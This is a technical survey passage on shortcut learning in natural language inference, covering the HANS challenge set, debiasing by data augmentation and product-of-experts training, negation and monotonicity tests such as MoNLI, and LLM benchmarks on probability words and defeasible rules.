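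Román Jaimes's test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, as in Kaushik and colleagues' study, but here they also targeted the same kinds of cue. The judges assumed that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene, a stricter standard than SNLI's annotators used. Román Jaimes tested only on SNLI and its rewritten pairs, so this result doesn't answer Huang and colleagues' objection that such gains may not carry over to other data.

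## Word overlap and sentence structure

On most MNLI pairs the words alone are enough to find the label, which is why a fine-tuned RoBERTa could label so many scrambled pairs correctly. Other pairs depend on sentence structure. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the two sentences contain the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) generated thousands of such pairs to test whether models use sentence structure or only compare words. The resulting dataset, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), is a challenge set, a collection of test items on which a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer.

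### Three heuristics and the data that teach them

HANS tests for three heuristics, rules that a model could follow without working out what either sentence means.

| Heuristic | Rule | Pair where it works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
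| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." "The actor slept." |

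A constituent is a group of words that forms a grammatical unit. In the sentence about the senator, "the lawyer danced" is an unbroken run of words but not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near". In the last example, "the actor slept" is a complete clause, but "if" leaves open whether it happened. Every constituent is an unbroken run, and every unbroken run consists of words from the premise, so the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap.

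MNLI's training set supports all three heuristics. In 2,158 entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and only 261 such pairs have another label, so the lexical overlap heuristic is right for 89% of these pairs. Within those totals, the subsequence heuristic has 1,274 supporting cases and 72 contradicting ones, and the constituent heuristic has 1,004 and 58. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise has a negation that is missing from the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". These may not count against the heuristic, because a model can learn to label them as contradictions from the missing negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

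Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, recounted the overlap cases and got nearly the same split, 2,139 against 241 exceptions. They also took models based on Llama-2-7B that they had fine-tuned on MNLI and trained them further on machine-written pairs chosen to contain no exceptions, so that every entailed hypothesis consisted of words from its premise and no other hypothesis did. Accuracy then fell towards zero on the HANS items where the hypothesis overlaps with the premise but is not entailed.

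### Four models on HANS

McCoy and colleagues wrote the items from templates. One template has the premise "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" and a hypothesis made of the second noun and the verb, as in the pair about the senator. Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 items per template, the total is 30,000. Every noun in the core vocabulary is a plausible subject or object for the verbs, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, like a book reading a student.

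The items have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart here. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but a typical reader would assume not. The evaluators count both "neutral" and "contradiction" answers from a model trained on MNLI as non-entailment. Half the items are entailed, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

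The researchers trained four models on MNLI: one that ignored word order, one that read the words in sequence, one that received a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and BERT. All four did well on MNLI's test set and were nearly perfect on the HANS items where the heuristics give the right answer. Where the heuristics give the wrong answer, most scores were below 10% because the models almost always answered "entailment".

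BERT's few successes were uneven. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, and 39% on conjunctions such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 49% when the hypothesis was a clause under "if" or a similar word. Since it was also right every time on entailed pairs of the same form, such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran", it must have responded to the difference between "because" and "if" at least some of the time. But it scored 0% when the hypothesis was the other clause, always accepting inferences such as "The lawyer danced" from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced".

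People find HANS harder than MNLI. Ninety-five crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS, while crowdworkers scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists who had not seen HANS scored 97% on a small sample of it. The crowdworkers' errors on HANS were split about evenly between entailed and non-entailed items, so word overlap doesn't seem to have caused them.

### Representation or training data

BERT might fail because its pretrained representations lack information about sentence structure, or because MNLI does not train it to use that information. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mostly to the training data. In earlier tests, the same pretrained BERT had done well at subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "is" over "are" in "The senator near the lawyers is late", which requires telling the subject from the other nouns. Fine-tuning on a dataset as small as MNLI is unlikely to have erased that ability.

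To supply the missing examples, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI. BERT then did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. It could have done so by memorising the templates, so they repeated the training with some templates held out. BERT handled some of the held-out types but scored 0% on entailed passives, probably because the added data still contained many passives that were not entailed.

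Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested whether BERT lacks information about sentence structure or already represents it but has not been trained to use it. If BERT already represents structure, a few examples of one construction should improve its answers on others; otherwise, it should need many examples of each. They took hypotheses from MNLI as premises and paired each with a copy whose subject and object were swapped, labelled non-entailment. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI, at most 0.3% of its size.

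On HANS items where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, BERT's average accuracy rose from 28% to 73% with the largest set of added training pairs, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 19% to 100% with only 405 added pairs. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the added pairs did not contain, from 41% to 89% on items with prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on items with relative clauses. Adding scrambled sentences with random labels had no effect, so the structure of the added pairs mattered. However, BERT now rejected some overlapping hypotheses that the premise did entail.

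Performance on passives barely improved. Even with 1,215 added pairs, BERT got only 13% of the non-entailed passive examples right, and adding passive sentences instead of swapped ones lowered this to 1%. Min and colleagues concluded that the pretrained representations may be inadequate for passives. The agreement tests would not have revealed this, because a model needs only to find the subject, "senators", to choose "were" in "The senators were helped by the managers". To reject the inference "The senators helped the managers", it must also identify the subject of a passive verb as the one who receives the help.

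Better pretraining makes a large difference too. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned similar-sized versions of BERT and RoBERTa on the same MNLI data. On the items where lexical overlap misleads, BERT scored 9.5% and RoBERTa 80.5%. MNLI's few exceptions were thus enough for RoBERTa to learn most of what BERT missed. A model with stronger representations of structure needs fewer examples to start using them, so the two explanations work together.

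### Identical training, different results

BERT's 0% on subject-object swaps came from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores varied much more on HANS. The table shows accuracy on several types of non-entailed item, with the single 2019 run for comparison.

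| Type of item | 2019 run | Lowest of 100 | Mean of 100 | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 18% | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 39% | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Clause under "if" or "unless" | 49% | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| Clause under a verb such as "said" | 22% | 2% | 17% | 42% |

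The 2019 result for swaps was therefore at the bottom of a wide range, though the average run still did much worse than chance. Passives are the exception because every run failed on them, which fits the view that BERT represents them poorly.

McCoy, Min and Linzen attribute the spread to the many different settings of the weights that fit MNLI equally well, with small accidents of training deciding which one a run settles on. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. They sorted the same 100 models by whether they resisted the overlap heuristic, and found that the two groups sit in separate basins of the training loss, which are low regions with higher loss between them. Further training on MNLI would be unlikely to move a model from one basin to the other.

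A HANS score from one run of an encoder is therefore weak evidence about the method that produced it. Published baselines for BERT's base version average 57% over the 100 runs above, but two recent studies got 52%, and a 2019 study reported 62.4%. The difference between the highest and lowest baselines is larger than many of the improvements that papers have claimed.

### Training a model to ignore a known shortcut

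Adding examples requires someone to write them. Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the training objective. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a small "bias-only" model that can use nothing but the shortcut. For HANS, it sees features such as whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise and whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words. They then freeze it and train the main model together with it, in a combination known as a product of experts:

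$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Here $p$ holds the main model's probabilities for the three labels, and $b$ holds the bias-only model's. The combined prediction $\hat{p}$ multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the products to sum to one. Training minimises the cross-entropy of $\hat{p}$ but updates only the main model, which predicts alone at test time.

An invented example shows why this weakens the shortcut. In cross-entropy training, each pair pushes the entailment score up or down by the gap between the predicted probability of entailment and the right answer, 1 if the pair is entailed and 0 if not. Suppose the main model initially gives each label a probability of 1/3. In ordinary fine-tuning, each of MNLI's 2,158 entailed overlap pairs pushes the entailment score up by 2/3, and each of the 261 non-entailed ones pushes it down by 1/3. The pushes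 total about 1,439 up and 87 down, so the model quickly learns to predict entailment from overlap.

Now suppose the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 whenever all the words overlap. The combined prediction then also starts at 0.9. Each entailed pair pushes it up by only 0.1 and each exception pushes it down by 0.9, for totals of 216 up and 235 down. Because these nearly cancel, overlap by itself no longer moves the main model towards entailment, and the main model has to learn other features that separate the entailed pairs from the exceptions.

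The mathematical justification rests on an assumption. Let $x^b$ be the shortcut features of a pair and $x^{-b}$ everything else about it. If the two are independent once the label $c$ is known, then

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

The bias-only model supplies $p(c \mid x^b)$, and $p(c)$ is nearly constant on MNLI because the three labels are about equally common. The main model therefore only has to learn $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the probability of the label given everything but the shortcut. When the assumption fails, the method can overcorrect. Clark and colleagues added an artificial cue to MNLI, along with a second token that marked the pairs where the cue was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model on those pairs, and gave the label the cue indicated a probability of 22.5% when it should have given about 33%.

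In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) use a deliberately weak model, trained in the ordinary way, as the bias-only model, so it doesn't have to be built by hand. They expect the weak model to pick up whatever shortcuts are easiest. They combine it with the main model in the same way, by adding the two models' scores before the softmax.

Clark and colleagues' product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% but lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method, which gave more weight to the training pairs that the bias-only model got wrong, raised HANS accuracy to 69.2%. Results varied a lot from run to run, and Clark and colleagues suspected that combining two models increased the variation.

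### Finding the shortcuts automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK looks for shortcuts without a predefined list, checks whether a model relies on them, and trains against them. GPT-4o reads batches of training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether more than half of the words are shared. Statistical tests keep only the patterns that predict a label. For MNLI, ten of 625 candidates remained, three of them versions of word overlap.

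A pattern that predicts labels in the data need not influence the model, so the next step is a causal intervention. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second LLM checks the label. If the model's probability for the associated label falls, the model was relying on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing the overlap patterns had the largest effects, lowering the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average. These patterns influenced RoBERTa too, even though it gets most of HANS's overlap items right, so reliance on the heuristic is a matter of degree. The measured effects are upper limits, because the edits often removed several patterns at once. A human reviewer checked 50 edited MNLI pairs and found that the original label was no longer correct for five of them.

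The strongest predictor of a label in the data was a premise containing "always", "all" or "every" paired with a hypothesis containing "never", "none" or "no". Neither model showed a reliable dependence on this pattern, but the test had only 27 usable pairs and could have missed a modest effect.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns as input to a bias-only model and trained with a product of experts. A variant also gave extra weight to under-represented combinations of label and pattern. The table shows mean accuracy ± standard deviation over three runs. The first three columns cover only the items where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

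| Model and training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 1.7 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 | 63.8 ± 4.1 |
| BERT, with extra weights | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 34.7 ± 0.9 | 65.0 ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
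| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 ± 2.9 | 36.4 ± 5.1 | 52.0 ± 4.4 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |
| RoBERTa, with extra weights | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 39.8 ± 6.8 | 55.2 ± 3.8 | 78.6 ± 0.6 |

BERT's gain of about 45 points on overlap items is far too large to be explained by variation between runs. Its best figure is still uncertain, because with three runs and a standard deviation of nearly 19 points, the true average could easily be ten points higher or lower. The one-point difference between the two BERT variants on those items is not meaningful. The gains are also smaller than the effect of switching to RoBERTa, which with ordinary training beats BERT with either method on all three heuristics. Neither model comes close to solving the subsequence items.

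### Large language models on the same items

LLMs answering from a prompt do not necessarily share a heuristic that encoders learned from MNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight LLMs on Shortcut Suite, a collection that includes 3,000 HANS items for each heuristic. Some prompts had no examples, some had three MNLI examples, and some told the model to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy for three of the models, first on entailed items, then on non-entailed items.

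| Model | Prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No examples | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| GPT-4 | Three examples | 97 / 99 | 91 / 71 | 94 / 92 |
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 94 / 100 | 98 / 61 | 96 / 94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No examples | 70 / 84 | 59 / 58 | 68 / 40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Three examples | 93 / 39 | 91 / 23 | 97 / 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Step by step | 75 / 77 | 65 / 59 | 79 / 35 |
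| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 67 / 41 | 62 / 54 | 78 / 35 |
| Llama 2 70B | Three examples | 100 / 4 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Step by step | 74 / 70 | 70 / 45 | 72 / 25 |

GPT-4 had no trouble with swapped subjects and objects or the other overlap items, which BERT mostly got wrong. It did worst on subsequence items, such as "The senator near the lawyer danced". Step-by-step reasoning improved its score on constituent items but lowered its score on subsequence items from 74% to 61%. A written chain of reasoning does not guarantee that the model analyses the sentence. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, Gemini-Pro was given a premise about a manager near a professor and wrote that the hypothesis about the professor "simply restates the same idea". These were ordinary LLMs instructed to reason, and reasoning models may behave differently.

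The three examples greatly changed the weaker models' answers. Llama 2 70B went from mixed answers to "entailment" almost every time. Three ordinary MNLI pairs probably didn't teach it a new rule about sentence structure. They more likely biased it towards "entailment", since its accuracy rose on entailed items and collapsed on the others. Without examples, Mistral-7B leaned the other way, scoring 96% on non-entailed overlap items and 54% on entailed ones. A high score on only one half of HANS can therefore reflect a bias towards one answer rather than an ability to judge entailment.

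Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger LLMs rely on shortcuts more than smaller ones do when the prompt does not ask for reasoning. Their results only partly support this. With examples in the prompt, accuracy on non-entailed items falls with size across the three Llama 2 models. Without examples, the 70-billion-parameter model does better than the 13-billion one on two of the three heuristics, and GPT-4 does better than all the Llama 2 models.

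*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4o, which scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS with no examples in the prompt. Adding a text diagram of each sentence's meaning, which spells out who did what to whom, raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered MNLI accuracy to 75%. The diagrams of two sentences often differ even when the sentences mean the same thing, and this pushed GPT-4o towards answering "non-entailment" in general. That shift raises scores on HANS, where word overlap makes the non-entailed items look like entailments, but lowers them on MNLI. The higher HANS score is therefore not clear evidence that GPT-4o handled sentence structure better.

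GPT-4o's 82% is above the crowdworkers' 76% but well below the linguists' 97%. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its score is a poor guide to how the strongest models of 2026 would do. Testing those models on HANS could inflate their scores, because the items and the code that generates them have been public since 2019 and may be in the training data. New templates with new vocabulary would avoid this problem and also show whether subsequence items are still the hardest.

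## Negation, quantifiers, numbers and probability words

In HANS, the label depends on the order and grouping of the words, but in some other sentence pairs it depends on a single small word or number. Adding "not", changing "some" to "all" or changing 350 to 750 can turn an entailment into a contradiction. A model that relies on word overlap will tend to miss such a change because almost all the other words stay the same.

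### Stress tests built from a model's errors

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted 100 of a strong pre-BERT model's errors on MNLI by probable cause. They attributed 29% to misleading word overlap, 13% to negation words, 5% to antonyms and 4% to numbers, and found no obvious cause for 26%. They then wrote programs that generate thousands of test items aimed at these weaknesses.

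Competence tests require a particular skill, such as comparing quantities. Distraction tests add an always-true phrase to an ordinary MNLI pair without changing the correct label. The noise test misspells one word of the hypothesis. The last column below gives the range of scores for four leading models of the time, which scored 70–74% on ordinary MNLI pairs. Guessing would score 33%.

| Test | Kind | What changes | Example | Accuracy |
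|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Competence | The hypothesis repeats the premise with one word replaced by its opposite | "I love the Cinderella story." "I hate the Cinderella story." | 12–36% |
| Numbers | Competence | The hypothesis alters a number or adds "more than" or "less than" | "350 pounds of cement" becomes "less than 750 pounds of cement" | 21–30% |
| Word overlap | Distraction | The hypothesis gains an irrelevant phrase | "... and true is true" | 47–58% |
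| Negation | Distraction | The hypothesis gains an irrelevant phrase with "not" | "... and false is not true" | 40–52% |
| Length | Distraction | The premise gains "and true is true" five times | "... and true is true and true is true ..." | 48–64% |
| Spelling | Noise | Two letters change places, or a neighbouring key replaces one | "teh" for "the" | 51–68% |

The competence scores are mostly below chance because word overlap between the premise and hypothesis leads the models to the wrong answer. The sentences in an antonym pair differ by one word, and most errors on these pairs were false predictions of entailment. The neutral number pairs are entailed pairs with the premise and hypothesis swapped. For example, "less than 750 pounds" does not entail "350 pounds", but the models often predicted entailment for such pairs too.

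In the negation test, models wrongly answered "neutral" more often, probably because the added words made the two sentences less alike. If they had treated "not" as a sign of contradiction, they would have predicted contradiction more often. The test also doesn't measure whether models can interpret a negation that affects the answer, since the added phrase "false is not true" has no bearing on the rest of the sentence.

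### A gap in the data or a limit of the model

As with BERT's failures on HANS, a low score on a stress test could come from a gap in the training data or from a limit of the model. To find out which, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained an MNLI model further on a small number of stress-test items, then retested it on both the stress test and ordinary MNLI. If the stress-test score rises to match the MNLI score and the MNLI score holds, the original data had a gap. If neither score moves, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the MNLI score falls, this suggests that habits that help on one dataset hurt on the other.

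They tried this on two pre-BERT models, and all three outcomes occurred. After training on 100 extra items, ESIM recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy on the word overlap and negation tests and stayed accurate on MNLI. Neither model improved much on the spelling or length tests, even when the researchers gave ESIM access to individual letters. On the number test, ESIM recovered all of its lost accuracy with only 100 items, but its MNLI accuracy dropped substantially.

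ESIM cannot have learned arithmetic from a hundred examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules, based on cues such as "more than" and "less than", score above 80% on the number test, so the model could do well by learning the quirks of the program that generated the examples.

Even the first outcome, a quick recovery, needs careful interpretation because the extra training items and the test items contain the same added phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple network on MNLI plus a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" attached. Its score on the negation test rose from 51% to 69%. When they replaced the phrase with "green is not red", the score fell to 49%. The network had learned to ignore one particular phrase. A quick recovery therefore shows that a model can fit the new items, but it doesn't show what the model learned from them. Testing on material that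 differs from the extra training items is a better check, and the next experiment does this.

### Why "not" reverses an entailment

"Ana is walking a dog" entails "Ana is walking an animal", but not the reverse, since the animal could be a goat. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. "Ana is not walking an animal" entails "Ana is not walking a dog", but not the reverse, since she could still be walking a goat.

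The reason is a fact about sets. Let $D$ be the situations in which Ana is walking a dog, and $A$ those in which she is walking an animal. Every member of $D$ is in $A$, so every situation outside $A$ is also outside $D$:

$$D \subseteq A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \overline{A} \subseteq \overline{D}$$

Linguists call this behaviour monotonicity. A position in a sentence is upward monotone if replacing a word there with a more general one preserves truth, and downward monotone if replacing it with a more specific one does. "Not" turns an upward position into a downward one. Quantifiers such as "every" and "some" also set the direction. The first position after "every" is downward and the second is upward, so "Every animal ran" entails "Every dog ran", which in turn entails "Every dog moved". With "some", both positions are upward.

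In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested whether models follow this rule. They built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 pairs, by taking sentences from SNLI and replacing one noun with a more general or more specific one that also occurs in SNLI. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Each pair appears in both directions, once as an entailment and once as neutral, so guessing scores 50%. The noun falls under "not" in 1,202 pairs and is in an upward position in the other 1,476.

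The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show the results after further training on some of the pairs with "not".

| Model trained on SNLI | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI, after further training | MoNLI with "not", after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

A score of 2.2% is far too low to come from guessing. BERT had learned that dogs are animals, but it applied this in the same direction with or without "not", which gives the wrong answer whenever "not" appears. SNLI provided little training on this difference, since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding them to the training data made almost no difference, probably because most of them do not depend on replacing a word with a more general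 or specific one.

For the further training, Geiger and colleagues split the pairs by noun, so that a model could not pass the test by memorising which noun pairs go with which label. Training pairs used nouns such as "person", "food" and "tree", while the 200 test pairs used others such as "dog", "building" and "car". BERT scored 90.0% on the test pairs and lost almost nothing on SNLI. By the reasoning of inoculation, its earlier failure came mostly from a gap in the training data. ESIM learned the new pairs too, but its SNLI score fell by 31 points.

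BERT's pretraining also mattered. The same network trained on these pairs from random starting weights reached only 62.3%, since it had not already learned which nouns are more general than others.

Whenever "not" occurs in MoNLI, it applies to the replaced noun, so a model could get every item right by reversing its answer whenever it sees "not" anywhere in the pair. That shortcut would fail on "The man who is not smiling has a dog", where "has a dog" is still an upward position.

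### Reading a vector and replacing it

Correct answers on new nouns do not show how BERT reaches them. Geiger and colleagues wrote down the rule that it would have to carry out:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns, either specific to general or general to specific.
2. If "not" is present, reverse the relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result runs from specific to general, and "neutral" otherwise.

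If BERT works this way, some vector inside it should hold the relation from step 1, and its later layers should use that vector. The researchers looked at 36 vectors, those for the start marker and the two replaced nouns after each of BERT's 12 layers.

One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's vectors, while the model stays fixed. A powerful enough probe can memorise the answers, so the researchers also trained each probe on random labels and checked that it did much worse. The probes recovered the noun relation accurately from nearly all 36 places. This shows that the information is present, but later layers might never use it, since a vector can carry a property, such as the length of a word, that has no effect on the answer.

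To test whether BERT uses the relation between the nouns, the researchers ran it on one sentence pair, replaced a single vector with the corresponding vector from a run on another pair, and let the remaining layers finish. For example, the first pair might be "The park does not have trees" and "The park does not have elms". The nouns go from general to specific, "not" reverses this, and the answer is "entailment". The second pair might be "Max owns a pug" and "Max owns a dog", which goes from specific to general and is also an entailment. The researchers would then copy the vector for "dog" into the first run in place of the vector for "elms". If the "dog" vector carries the relation, BERT combines "specific to general" with the "not" in the first pair, and its answer changes to "neutral".

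Both pairs were entailments to begin with, so copying the second pair's answer could not produce the change. More generally, if $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the noun relations in the two pairs, the rule predicts:

$$\text{answer to pair 1 after the swap} = \begin{cases} \text{unchanged} & \text{if } r_1 = r_2 \\ \text{reversed} & \text{if } r_1 \neq r_2 \end{cases}$$

The researchers partially searched all 36 places and chose the most promising, the hypothesis noun's vector after the third layer. They made about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of MoNLI items. They then searched the results and found groups of items within which every swap had the predicted effect. The four largest groups contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 items.

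"Partially embeds" refers to these groups. Within each group, BERT's vector plays the same causal role as the relation in the rule, but the groups together cover only 245 of the 2,678 items, about 9%. The largest group is not a random sample, since its items draw on only 13 of the 69 nouns that the dataset uses as the more specific term. BERT may have a version of the rule that works for some families of words, or it may store the relation in different places for different items. The researchers searched only one place fully and swapped whole vectors, so their result is a lower limit on how far BERT follows the rule.

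They calculated that random effects would be extremely unlikely to produce even one group larger than 20. But the calculation assumes that each swap has an independent effect, and the effects are related in a real network, so the tiny probability is weaker support for the rule than it appears. The better evidence is that the groups contain both relations, so some swaps had to reverse the answer, and those swaps did reverse it.

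Chen and Gao (2022), in *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, probed BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa for a wider range of information. The probes were over 90% accurate at identifying which words make two sentences contradict each other, but only 50–66% accurate at identifying whether each word is in an upward or downward monotone position. The best simple word vectors that ignore context reached 52% on monotonicity. Fine-tuning on MNLI raised the probes' monotonicity accuracy by about three points for four of the five models, while it improved probes for sentiment and factual relations by 10 to 28 points. This agrees with the MoNLI result that general NLI data teaches little about monotonicity.

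The figures depend on the probe as well as the model. BERT's smaller version scored 58.5% on the contradiction task with a simpler probe and 91.6% with a slightly more complex one. An automatic tool labelled the training data for the monotonicity probes, which may have lowered their scores.

### Inferences that go beyond the literal meaning

Quantifiers also create implicatures, which a sentence suggests but does not strictly imply. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo did not eat all of it, but the speaker can add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction. A presupposition is something the speaker takes for granted, and unlike an ordinary entailment, it still holds when the sentence is negated. "Jo's cat yawned" and "Jo's cat didn't yawn" both presuppose that Jo has a cat.

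*Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) uses more than 25,000 generated pairs to test how MNLI-trained models label implicatures and presuppositions. Logically, the step from "some" to "not all" is neutral, but a reader who draws the implicature labels it entailment. BERT reliably chose entailment. It also recognised several kinds of presupposition, including some under negation, but it treated "or" and "and" as synonyms. Three experts examined 200 MNLI pairs and found almost no examples of the inferences tested, so BERT probably learned much of this ability in pretraining.

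BERT's successes under negation are weak evidence that it interpreted "not". A presupposition holds whether or not the sentence is negated, so a model that ignored "not" would give the same correct answer. Ignoring "not" also caused BERT's poor score on MoNLI.

### Probability words and fixed answers

Words such as "probably", "might" and "must" follow their own rules of inference. If Savir will probably be at a party, then Savir might be there, but it is not certain. Two events that are each probable may not be probable together. If Savir and Ashwin each have a 60% chance of coming, independently, the chance that both come is 36%.

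In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026), Hasan, Greff and Grissom tested 29 LLMs on 13 inference patterns involving probability words, ten valid and three invalid. They asked each question in a plain form, such as "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?", and in a negated form, such as "Is it false that ...?", which reverses the correct answer. A model that always answers "yes" would be right on about half the questions. They therefore calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and reported the lower of the two as the "competence floor". Always answering "yes" gives a floor of 0, and random answers give 0.5.

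Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, had an overall accuracy of 54.8%, but it was right on 94% of the "yes" questions and only 9.5% of the "no" questions. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the highest, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. Many of the other 20 strongly favoured one answer whatever the question.

Rewording the questions also changed the answers. When the researchers replaced "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?" with "Is it not correct that ...?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that ...?", average accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Changing the premises could also matter. Qwen3 14B always rejected the false inference about two probable events when it concerned two people at one party, but only 4% of the time when it concerned one person doing two things. The names and the type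 of event had little effect on most models.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail at this reasoning, but their results do not support that conclusion for the strongest models. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" usually invites agreement, and someone who thinks it is correct answers "yes". The benchmark marks that answer wrong. Sonnet's score of 17.5% on a yes-or-no question is well below chance, which suggests that it mostly read the question in the everyday way.

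The floor includes a similar form, "Does it not follow that ...?", on which the best models did especially badly. On the plain questions, Gemma 4 31B was right on 98% of both the valid and the invalid inferences, and Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 89% of the valid and 87% of the invalid ones. The evidence that the weaker models fail is stronger, since only ten of the 29 models score above 50% on both valid and invalid inferences even when every question is plain.

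Most of the 29 models are small and open. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and counted only the first word of the answer, so the benchmark measures direct answering. Reasoning models might do better when allowed to work through the question.

### Negation with exceptions

Contracts, medical guidance and tax law often state defeasible rules, which hold by default but give way to exceptions. In *LOGicalThought*, Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite hypotheses from existing NLI datasets in these fields to make them harder. Some of the new hypotheses contain a negation, such as "Infections were not the most common adverse events recorded in the primary trial". Others have the form "If ..., then ..." or add an exception with "unless".

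Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.2% on the original contract items and 62.7% on the rewritten ones. On clinical trials, its score fell from 81.2% to 69.0%. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, scored about 70% on the rewritten contract items, but only between 61% and 62% when asked to write an analysis before choosing a label.

Some of the drop may come from the labels. Under the instructions given to GPT-4o, a sentence of the form "[rule] unless [exception]" is contradicted when the exception holds. For example, the premise that Monday is a holiday would contradict the hypothesis "The museum opens on Monday unless Monday is a holiday". But the premise does not make this hypothesis false, because it leaves open what happens on holidays. The researchers checked 100 items per dataset by hand and judged the labels correct, but a careful reader could dispute labels of this kind. "Unless"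 items make up 314 of the 1,000 contract items, and only some of them carry the disputed label, so these labels probably explain only part of the drop.

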